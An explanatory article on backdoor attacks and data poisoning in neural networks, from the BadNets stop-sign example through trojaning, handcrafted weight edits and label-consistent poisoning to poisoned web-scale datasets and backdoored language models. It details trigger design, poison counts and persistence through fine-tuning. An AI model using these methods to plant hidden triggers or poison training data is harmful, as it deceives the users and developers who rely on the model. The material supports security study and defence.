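# Backdoor attacks on neural networks: from the BadNets threat model to poisoned web-scale training data

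## Backdoors, poisoned data and how training sets are collected

A backdoor attack on a neural network hides a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal the attacker chose. On all other inputs the network performs as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which is adding or changing some of the training examples. Research on backdoors in deep networks dates from 2017, when researchers imagined the attacker as a dishonest firm that trained networks for its customers. Developers have since started training on text and images from the open web, so the possible attackers now include people who publish or edit a page there.

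### Training, and a sticker on a stop sign

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, often millions or billions of them. An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a probability for each class it can name; the class with the highest probability is its answer. Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Developers collect a training set of inputs with known right answers, choose a loss function that measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to bring the total loss down. With inputs $x_i$, labels $z_i$, loss $L$ and a network $F_\Theta$ whose parameters are $\Theta$, training looks for

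$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} L(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i).$$

The sum runs over all $S$ examples and treats clean and poisoned ones alike. In practice, the algorithms look for good parameters because finding the best ones is intractable in general. Developers then check the result on a validation set of examples they held back from training.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the threat using a road-sign classifier. In this example, an attacker takes photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them, labels them as speed-limit signs and adds them to the training set. The trained network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies those with a sticky note as speed-limit signs. This hidden rule is the backdoor, the sticky note is its trigger, and the misclassification is the target behaviour, which is what the attacker wants the network to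 do. In a language model, the trigger might be a word or phrase, and the target behaviour might be a stretch of text.

Two measurements describe how well such an attack works, and an attacker needs both to be high. In the usual definitions, given in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), the attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, and clean accuracy is the model's performance on unmodified inputs. If a network misreads 950 out of 1,000 stop signs with sticky notes as speed limits, the attack success rate is 95%. If it also gets 94% of ordinary photographs right, as an honestly trained network would, an owner who tests only on ordinary photographs has no reason to reject it.

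### Why a network can learn a rare rule

Gu and colleagues offered an intuition for how a few poisoned examples can install a rule without disturbing the network's other behavior. They imagined two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and another that only detects the sticky note, with a final layer that overrides the first whenever the second detects it. An attacker who cannot change the design of the victim's network cannot add a second one. But a large network can do both jobs with a single set of parameters, and training on poisoned examples can find such parameters.

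*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) makes the idea of spare room precise. Its simplest case is a linear classifier, which answers yes or no according to the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$, a weighted sum of the input's features. Suppose that real inputs never use some direction in feature space, and let the trigger $\eta$ be a step in that direction. Training can then add a multiple of $\eta$ to the weights, giving $w + c\eta$. This doesn't change the score of a real input, because $\langle \eta, x\rangle = 0$. The score of a triggered input $x + \eta$ moves by $c\lVert\eta\rVert^2$ (provided that $w$ had no component along $\eta$), and a large enough $c$ flips the answer. Fitting the poison doesn't increase the loss on clean data, so an algorithm that minimises total loss will fit both. Manoj and Blum call this "learning two classifiers in one". They also show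 that when a model has many more dimensions than the data occupy, a randomly chosen direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker need not know what the real data look like.

"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" proposes a general measure called memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily while still labeling real data correctly. Some natural learning problems have a memorization capacity of zero, and no backdoor, as the paper defines it, can succeed on them.

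Their theorem has a further consequence. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC is a standard measure of how rich the class of models is. The size of the clean training set does not occur in the expression. As clean data pile up, the poison can therefore become a vanishing fraction of the whole and still work, so long as there is enough of it in absolute terms.

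This result may not carry over to modern systems. The theorem concerns two-class problems and a learner that fits its training set perfectly. Its VC term also grows with the richness of the model, so it does not guarantee that a fixed number of examples will be enough for networks of every size. Manoj and Blum show that a stricter learner can reveal the poisoning. If the trigger is small, a linear learner that requires a wide margin between the classes will fail to fit a sufficiently poisoned training set.

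### Attacks that resemble backdoors

Backdoors are most closely related to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a normally trained model err. The attacker searches for a weakness the model already has, without tampering with its training. Gu and colleagues compare such weaknesses to bugs in ordinary software. Stickers can also fool a sign classifier that has no backdoor, but the attacker must use whatever pattern happens to work on that network, while someone who plants a backdoor can choose an inconspicuous trigger in advance. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples could be prevented, reasoning that neural networks are meant to detect particular features and treat them specially.

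Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade a model on all inputs, which shows up in standard performance figures. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which poisoning 10% of the training data caused a jointly trained model to misclassify one class 99% of the time. Testing the model on a validation set would have revealed the problem.

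False claims that a model repeats without any trigger are harder to distinguish from backdoors. For example, someone might plant a false claim about a company in a model's training text so that the model repeats it to anyone who asks about the company. The closest category in NIST's taxonomy is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers on a few chosen inputs without altering those inputs. In NIST's account, a backdoor attacker has to control both the training data and the later input. But the categories overlap, because NIST lists under targeted poisoning some attacks on language models in which a trigger word in the query spoils the answer, and those would count as backdoors by the definition above. The attacker also doesn't always have to supply the trigger, since ordinary users may type it themselves if it is a common phrase.

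In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something that a language model reads while in use, such as a web page or a document. The model follows them because it receives data and instructions through the same channel. The injection doesn't change the model's parameters and its effect lasts only while the text is in the model's input, whereas a backdoor is stored in the parameters and is present in every copy of the model. The same web page could in principle be used for both attacks, because crawlers also collect pages for training. Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the web, analysed 584,107 files from its July 2026 crawl that site owners had written for language models to read, and found prompt injections in a few.

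### Poisoning before 2017

Security researchers had been poisoning learning systems for about a decade before BadNets, mostly to make them useless. None of the early attacks described here planted a trigger for later use. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against Polygraph. This system extracted the strings of bytes that all copies of an internet worm had in common from suspicious network traffic, and used them as a filter. Polygraph's designers reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious traffic was irrelevant noise. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* showed that 50% could defeat it if the worm made the noise on purpose, by sending with each copy of itself a decoy that matched the copy in everything but the essential bytes. *Paragraph*, also from 2006, described an attack that needed no mislabelled decoys. The worm carried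 superfluous features, which the learner built into its filter, and later copies got through by leaving them out. A worm that Polygraph could have stopped after it had infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines could then reach 33%. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, from 2008, attacked the SpamBayes filter with spam full of ordinary English words, so that legitimate mail came to look like spam. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 of these were enough to make the filter worthless. With good knowledge of one expected email, a narrower attack kept that email out of the inbox 90% of the time. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, from 2012, extended the approach to a standard classifier of the period. It assumed an attacker who knows the training data, which is rarely realistic but gives a worst case.

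### Poisoning rate and poison count

The amount of poison in an attack can be stated as a rate or a count. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of all training examples. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples. An attacker who plants 250 items does the same work whether the training set has 100,000 examples or a billion, but the poisoning rate is 0.25% in the first case and 0.000025% in the second.

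Much of the later argument about web-scale poisoning depends on whether the rate or the count of poisoned examples decides if an attack succeeds. If the rate decides, larger training sets are harder to attack, because the attacker must plant more poisoned examples. If the count decides, a larger set offers no such protection and makes the poison harder to find. Larger models also call for larger training sets. A 2022 estimate of the best use of a fixed computing budget, called Chinchilla after the model behind it, recommends about 20 tokens of text (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or about ten trillion tokens for a model with 500 billion parameters.

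A poisoning rate is also hard to interpret without knowing its unit. When Nelson and colleagues added 204 attack emails to 10,000 messages, the poison made up 2% of the messages. But in one version of the attack, those emails contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set, so the poison made up about 86% of the tokens. Some studies of language models count documents and others count tokens, and the two rates can differ a good deal if the poisoned documents are unusually long or short.

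### Lists of addresses and stored snapshots

No one can read a training set of billions of items. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms of such web-scale datasets, distributed and centralized.

A distributed dataset is a list of web addresses with accompanying data, typically captions or labels, and each user downloads the items separately. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage maintainers from distributing copies. The content at an address can change after the maintainers have looked at it, and split-view poisoning exploits this.

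A centralized dataset is a stored snapshot of pages that a curator collects at one time and distributes to everyone. Curators often make a new snapshot each month. Wikipedia and Common Crawl both work this way, and Common Crawl's archive for October 2026 has 2.16 billion pages. Changes made to a page after it is copied, whether malicious edits or corrections, do not affect the snapshot, so frontrunning poisoning relies on a malicious edit being live when the page is copied. Old snapshots stay in use for a long time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) trained its language models partly on Wikipedia text with a cutoff of March 2023.

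Developers filter, deduplicate and sample web snapshots before training on them. The Allen Institute for AI published its whole process for Olmo 3, which began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. Rules that removed blocklisted sites, very short or very long pages, repetitive text, spam phrases and anything not in English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. After sampling by topic and by a classifier's quality score, 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mixture and supplied 76% of its tokens, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. The sampling also repeated some of the documents that scored well. A planted page might therefore be removed before training or, less often, appear in it several times, so the number of pages an attacker publishes can differ from the number of poisoned documents in the training data.

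### The stages of training a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token from the text before it. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses general text. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, on 5.93 trillion tokens. This is about 850 tokens per parameter, far above the Chinchilla estimate of the best ratio for a fixed compute budget. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens of more selective material, with a lot of mathematics, code and questions with answers. The next stage, of 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model), taught the models to handle long documents.

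Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant in steps that use different kinds of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests with suitable answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, for instance when a program confirms that a mathematical result is right.

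Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, under 1% of the pretraining figure, so the same amount of poison would make up a share about 130 times as large. But an attacker usually can't reach this data by publishing a web page, because developers assemble post-training sets from chosen collections and from text that other models generate. Developers may also, as NIST notes, draw on large numbers of human contributors, and any of them could be the attacker.

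## The BadNets attack by a dishonest trainer

In BadNets, released in August 2017, Gu and colleagues asked what a dishonest trainer could hide in a neural network trained for a customer. Training a large image classifier could then take weeks on many graphics processors, more than most people or firms owned. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sold training, or the machines for it, as a cloud service. Two days before the deadline of the field's largest conference that year, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its ceiling of $144 an hour. A customer who pays someone else to train a network receives a file of numbers, and nobody can tell what the numbers mean by reading them.

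### What the user checks and what the trainer controls

The threat model has two parties. The user fixes the network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and the function that each neuron applies to its inputs, and sends this description to the trainer along with the training set. The trainer sends back parameters $\Theta'$. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, and so measures the network's accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ on a validation set $D_{\text{valid}}$ that the trainer has never seen. The user accepts the network only if

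$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*.$$

The threshold $a^*$ can come from the user's knowledge of the task, from a simpler network that the user trained in-house, or from a contract with the trainer.

The trainer can do almost anything before returning the parameters. They can add training examples with any labels, change settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), or set some of the parameters by hand. They can't change the architecture, because the user would notice.

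Write $\Theta^*$ for the parameters an honest trainer would have returned and $\Theta^{\text{adv}}$ for the attacker's. The attacker wants the network to pass the user's test, so

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{\text{adv}}}, D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*.$$

The attacker also wants the network to misbehave on the trigger. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equal 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let $l(x)$ be the label that the attacker wants for $x$. Then

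$$\forall x : \mathcal{P}(x) = 1, \quad \arg\max F_{\Theta^{\text{adv}}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x),$$

where $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest probability. Because $l$ depends on the input, the attacker can send every triggered image to one class, swap two classes, or do something more elaborate. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. The condition covers every triggered input. Many attacks fall somewhat short of that, so experiments report the attack success rate.

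A backdoored network can pass the user's test even if it is less accurate than an honestly trained one. If the user asks for 85% accuracy on clean inputs and an honest trainer would have delivered 90%, the backdoored network can be five points less accurate and still pass.

Gu and colleagues also considered users who download a finished network and adapt it to a related task, a practice known as transfer learning. The user keeps most of the parameters and retrains the rest on their own data, which can take a few hours on one processor. Here the attacker controls the downloaded network but not the retraining. In the 2019 journal version of the paper, Gu and colleagues gave this attacker three goals. The downloaded network must do well on its original task and the retrained network must do well on the new one. On any new input with the trigger, the retrained network must also give a different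 answer from the one that an honest download would have led to:

$$F^{\text{tl}}_{\Theta^{\text{adv,tl}}}(x) \neq F^{\text{tl}}_{\Theta^{*,\text{tl}}}(x).$$

This formula contains no target label. The new task may have classes that the original network was not trained on, so the attacker can only aim for any wrong answer.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. An honestly trained network classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in all the original images, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor.

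In BadNets, the dishonest trainer planted the backdoor by copying a random share of the training images, adding the trigger to the copies, giving them the labels the trainer wanted and putting them into the training set. The originals stayed in, so the training set contained the same digit under two labels, with only the trigger to distinguish them.

The single-target attacks aimed to make the network classify triggered images of one digit as another specific digit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of digits with the single-pixel trigger. The attack failed most often when turning a 1 into a 5, on 0.09% of triggered images. On clean images, the 90 networks had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.50% for the honestly trained network.

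The all-to-all attack, a more demanding version, made the network label every triggered digit as one higher, so that a 3 became a 4. The network still has to recognise the digit to do this, so it can't tie the trigger to one fixed answer. The attack succeeded on 99.44% of triggered images. The network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, slightly fewer than the honestly trained network did.

Gu and colleagues then looked at the network's first layer. The network was convolutional, meaning that it slides small filters over the image, each responding to a certain local pattern. In the backdoored networks, some of these filters appeared to recognise only the trigger. Training had thus produced a trigger detector within the architecture the user had fixed.

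Gu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned images in the training set, using 10%, 33% and 50%. A larger share lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones. The attack still worked at 10%, the lowest share they show, which meant at least 6,000 poisoned images, since MNIST has 60,000 training images. The experiment does not establish the minimum share needed, but a dishonest trainer has little reason to look for it, since they already control the training set and can easily poison more of it. In some runs, training did not converge until Gu and colleagues changed its settings, which a trainer can do but someone who only contributes images cannot.

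### Stickers on traffic signs

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used a detector called Faster R-CNN, which finds regions of a photograph that might contain a traffic sign and then classifies them. They trained it on 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, classed as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They pasted the triggers into the training photographs digitally, scaling each one to the sign but not matching the angle of view. In the targeted attack, they labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

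| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three attacks succeeded on more than 90% of stop signs with stickers. The introduction to the 2017 paper says clean accuracy fell by less than 1%, which is true for the yellow square and the flower, but it fell by 2.9 points for the bomb. The 2019 version makes the claim only for the yellow square.

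Accuracy fell more than average on speed-limit signs, the class that the attack makes the network assign to stop signs. It dropped by 5.4 points with the yellow square and by 12 with the bomb. The user in the threat model would miss this because they only check overall accuracy against a threshold, but a user who checked each class separately and knew roughly what an honestly trained network should score might have become suspicious.

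Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph doesn't show how often the attack works at different distances, at different angles or in different light, but it shows that a backdoor learned from digitally pasted squares can respond to a physical object.

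In an untargeted version of the attack, the trainer gave poisoned signs of every class random incorrect labels. The resulting network classified only 1.3% of signs correctly when the yellow square was present. The honestly trained network classified 82.0% of the same altered images correctly, down from 90.0% without the square, so the square's presence alone explains only a small part of the attacked network's drop in accuracy. The attack also lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.6 percentage points.

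The sign networks had no visible trigger filters in their first layer. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so no single small pattern identifies them. But in the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer.

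### Retraining the network on Swedish signs

These neurons mattered in the downloaded-model scenario. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to recognize five classes of Swedish signs. Following common practice, they kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained from scratch the three fully connected layers that turn those features into a decision. All the Swedish training images were clean.

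| Network the user downloaded | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons × 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived retraining in a weakened form. The retrained network correctly classified 61.6% of signs with the trigger, compared with 70.2% for a network retrained from a download without a backdoor. This 8.6-point gap is much smaller than the average drop of 25% stated in the abstract.

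To lower accuracy on triggered signs further, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by a factor $k$ before the user downloaded the network. This makes those neurons respond more strongly. With $k = 20$, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honestly trained network. They reported a 3% loss of clean accuracy, but by their own figures the strengthened network was 4.4 points below the honestly trained one and 6.6 below the version without strengthening. If the user had required 70% accuracy on clean signs, they would have accepted the network with $k = 10$ but rejected the one with $k = 20$. An attacker who doesn't know the user's threshold has to guess how large $k$ can be.

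The backdoor probably persists because retraining doesn't change the layers that contain the trigger neurons. Clean Swedish signs hardly activate these neurons, so training does little to adjust how the new layers respond to them. When the trigger appears, the neurons activate and the new layers receive input they were never trained to handle. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons were active in the Swedish network. They did not test retraining every layer, which might weaken the backdoor more.

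Some later attacks work better when the user adapts the model. BadBone, described in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026), has a backdoor that depends on this adaptation. In one test of the image model before any adaptation, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean model. After a user adapted the model by prompt learning, a form of customisation that takes little compute, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. The attacker doesn't need the user's data but must roughly predict what the user will do with the model. With a poorly matched substitute dataset, one adapted model was nearly useless at its intended task, which any user would notice.

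Backdoors in language models can also survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaked a model's confidential instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that backdoors survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data.

### Where users got their models

An attacker who shares a backdoored model needs someone to download it, so Gu and colleagues examined two popular sources of models. The Caffe Model Zoo was a public wiki page that listed 39 models in 2017, with links to files stored elsewhere. Each model's description was supposed to include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that lets a user detect any alteration. In the 2019 version of the paper, 20 of the 27 descriptions they checked had no hash. One well-known network had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 25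 user comments on it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash.

The second source, the library built into the Keras software, was supposed to check hashes automatically. But when Gu and colleagues replaced a model's listed hash with zeros, Keras still loaded the model because a bug had disabled the check. They reported the bug to the developers. They were looking for weaknesses in how models are distributed, and they report no backdoored model in either source.

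They recommended that model authors sign their files digitally, as software publishers do. The need has grown since then. The Hugging Face platform alone hosted more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attackers have already exploited some of the risks in this supply chain, and also propose signing. A signing standard for models now exists, and the chipmaker NVIDIA uses it for its own catalogue. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signatures on download is still a manual step, and the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) finds that few have adopted signing.

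Even universal signing would not protect users from a dishonest trainer who publishes the backdoored network. A signature proves only that a file comes from a certain publisher and that nobody has altered it since, so the backdoored network's signature would be valid. Malware scanners don't help much either. They look for harmful code in a model file, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes from a behaviour that the model has learned and that exists only in its weights.

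### Trojaning a model without its training data

The trainer in BadNets had the user's training set, but many people who might want to tamper with a published model lack its training data because developers often keep it private. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that an attacker can insert a backdoor without that data. Their attacker downloads a finished network, modifies it and publishes the result as if it were an ordinary or improved version.

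The method has three stages. The attacker first chooses a shape and position for the trigger, such as a small logo in a corner, and picks a neuron inside the network with strong connections to the layer before it. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels within that shape to bring the neuron's activation, $f_n(x)$, as close as possible to a high target value, $v$, by minimising $(v - f_n(x))^2$. In one example, this raised the activation from 0 to 107.

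Next, the attacker needs a substitute for the missing training data. For each of the network's classes, the same kind of search adjusts an image until the network assigns it to that class with high confidence. For the face-recognition network, the search started from an average of many faces. Most of the resulting images look nothing like the person they represent, but they are good enough to preserve the network's normal behaviour.

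Finally, the attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron. The retraining data contains each substitute image twice, once with its proper label and once with the trigger and the label the attacker wants. This is again data poisoning, except that the attacker made both the clean and the poisoned examples.

Liu and colleagues applied the attack to five networks. A face-recognition network with 38 layers identified 95.5% of the original faces as the attacker's chosen person when the trigger was added, and all of the faces from an outside collection. Its accuracy on clean inputs fell by 2.6 points. Attacks on speech and age recognition succeeded on every triggered input, and an attack on a network that judges the attitude of a sentence succeeded on about 90%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 3.5 points for these three networks. In a driving simulator, the attacked network steered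 a car off the track when a certain billboard stood by the road.

The attack also took little computation. Liu and colleagues ran it on a laptop. They describe it as taking less than a day, but they report 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, for producing the substitute faces. That is still far less than the weeks or months they give for training a network from the beginning.

An attacker who lacks the training data has less choice of trigger. Gu and colleagues could use any sticker they liked. When Liu and colleagues used an arbitrary logo as the trigger, the attack succeeded on only 64% of triggered images and clean accuracy dropped to 65%, because no particular neurons responded strongly to the logo. Computed triggers worked better but had to be fairly conspicuous. The backdoor worked on 98.8% of the original faces when the face trigger was opaque, but on only 36.2% when it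 was 70% transparent.

Liu and colleagues also ran a retraining test, although the 2019 version of BadNets describes their work as limited to outsourced training. They took a backdoored network that estimates age from a face and retrained its last two layers to recognise gender. Accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary faces and 56.0% on faces with the trigger, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. For an honest network, the trigger changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

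An attacker can also download a language model, tamper with it and republish it. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a serious security hole. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The article mentions no trigger, so this may have been poisoning without a backdoor in the strict sense.

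### A trainer who could do anything poisoned the data

Gu and colleagues allowed their trainer to set parameters by hand, but they did this only to strengthen the trigger neurons for the Swedish test. The backdoors themselves came from poisoned training data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) pointed out this mismatch and argued that the field had underestimated attackers who can edit parameters. They built backdoors by editing the weights of trained networks, without further training, so that neurons that normally contribute little would carry a signal from the trigger to the chosen class. Across four image datasets, the attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by about 3%.

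Weight editing also works on language models. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes how the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters. The model then acted normally until a particular error message appeared. Anthropic's model Claude worked out much of the technique.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a theoretical method, based on digital signatures, by which a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect the backdoor by testing the network, however many inputs they try. For some specific learning algorithms, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. In that construction, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data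 and tampers only with the random numbers. These proofs imply that testing cannot, in general, guarantee that a network trained by a stranger has no backdoor. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and researchers have developed several methods for finding or removing the kind that poisoning leaves behind.

Most research nevertheless followed Gu and colleagues' method of poisoning the training data, which has the great advantage for attackers of requiring little access. The sign detector learned its backdoor from relabelled photographs, and it would have done so no matter who had added them to the training set. The trainer's only other advantages were being able to choose how much data to poison and to change the settings when a run failed. Researchers soon asked how well the attack would work for someone who could do neither and could only contribute data.

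## Backdoors planted through the training data alone

Four months after BadNets, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described an attacker who only contributes training data. In its example, a company uses face recognition to decide who may enter its building. An insider adds a few dozen photographs to the training set, all labelled as a colleague with access to most rooms. The company trains the network as usual, and the network then identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as that colleague.

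This attacker doesn't know the design of the network or the other photographs in the training set, and can't adjust the training if the attack fails. They also have to keep the number of poisoned images low and the trigger hard to notice, in case someone looks through the data. The dishonest trainer in BadNets had none of these constraints and, in the digit experiments, poisoned at least 10% of the training set.

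### Glasses as a trigger

Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people. They kept separate frames for training, making poison and testing, so the attacker never used the company's own images. Without poison, the network recognised 97.8% of the test images.

They first tried blending a whole image $k$, such as a cartoon or random noise, into a photograph $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

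A small $\alpha$ makes the trigger faint, so the attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the poisoned images, which someone might inspect, and a larger one when activating the backdoor. With a random-noise trigger at $\alpha = 0.2$ in training and $0.5$ at test time, 115 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 97.4%.

An attacker can't blend noise into their own face in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tested glasses as a trigger by pasting pictures of them onto the faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%. The attack worked just as well when the sunglasses were faint in the poisoned images ($\alpha = 0.2$) and fully visible only in the test images. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, and other glasses never activated the backdoor.

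Poisoning 57 of 600,000 images is a rate of 0.0095%, about a thousandth of the 10% in BadNets. The true rate is somewhat higher because some of the 600,000 images were not in the training set. But the poison was more common among the images labeled as the target person. The average person in the dataset had about 470 images, so adding 57 poisoned ones would make them roughly 11% of the images under that name.

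The choice of trigger made a large difference. Using 57 poisoned images with faint black-framed reading glasses gave a success rate of only 7%, even when the glasses were large. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisoned images, every pair of glasses they tried worked more than 90% of the time.

They also tested real glasses on five volunteers, photographing each from five angles. For each volunteer, the poison consisted of photographs of the other four and some digitally edited images. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for two of the volunteers to pass as the target in every photograph. The other three sometimes failed even with 200.

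A much narrower attack used a single photograph as its trigger and needed only five poisoned images, which were copies of that photograph with slight random noise. It worked in all ten trials, but only on near-copies of the photograph.

Starting from a network that someone else had trained on clean faces protected against some triggers better than others. Chen and colleagues took a network whose first 37 layers had learned from 2.6 million clean photographs and retrained only the last layer on the poisoned set. They needed 230 images with pasted sunglasses, rather than 57, to exceed a 90% success rate. With the random-noise trigger, however, 11 images gave a success rate of 99.9%.

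### Poison with the right label

Every poisoned photograph in these attacks carried the wrong person's name. An insider can arrange that, but an outsider who supplies images can't if someone else labels them. Wrong labels can also reveal which images are poisoned. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) showed this in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as birds, dogs and airplanes. They poisoned 100 of the images using the BadNets method, then trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to find the images whose labels fitted worst. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images. A person looking through them would see pictures of other things labelled "bird", with the same odd pattern in the corner.

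An attacker might try to avoid this by adding the trigger only to real birds. Tsipras and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognise a bird by its shape and colouring, so it can classify these images correctly without learning the trigger.

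Their solution was to make the birds harder to recognise. Using a classifier of their own with parameters $\theta$, they altered each image $x$ slightly, in whatever way most increased the loss $L$ for its correct label $y$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a bird. The change makes the bird harder for a network to recognize, so the trigger, once added, becomes the easiest clue to the label. With 75 such images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten classes.

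Tsipras and colleagues checked this explanation by tracking the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training. The network had therefore learned to classify these images by the trigger rather than the bird.

A less noticeable version of the attack needed more poisoned images, at least 300 (0.6% of the training set). Developers often flip and crop training images at random, which can hide a pattern in one corner, so Tsipras and colleagues put a faint pattern in all four corners. When the faint pattern worked as a trigger more than 20% of the time, switching to a fully visible one at test time almost always worked.

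They also repeated the original BadNets attack, which uses wrong labels, on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 poisoned images were enough. Much of the drop from 10% therefore came from looking for the minimum, which Gu and colleagues had not done, rather than from a better attack.

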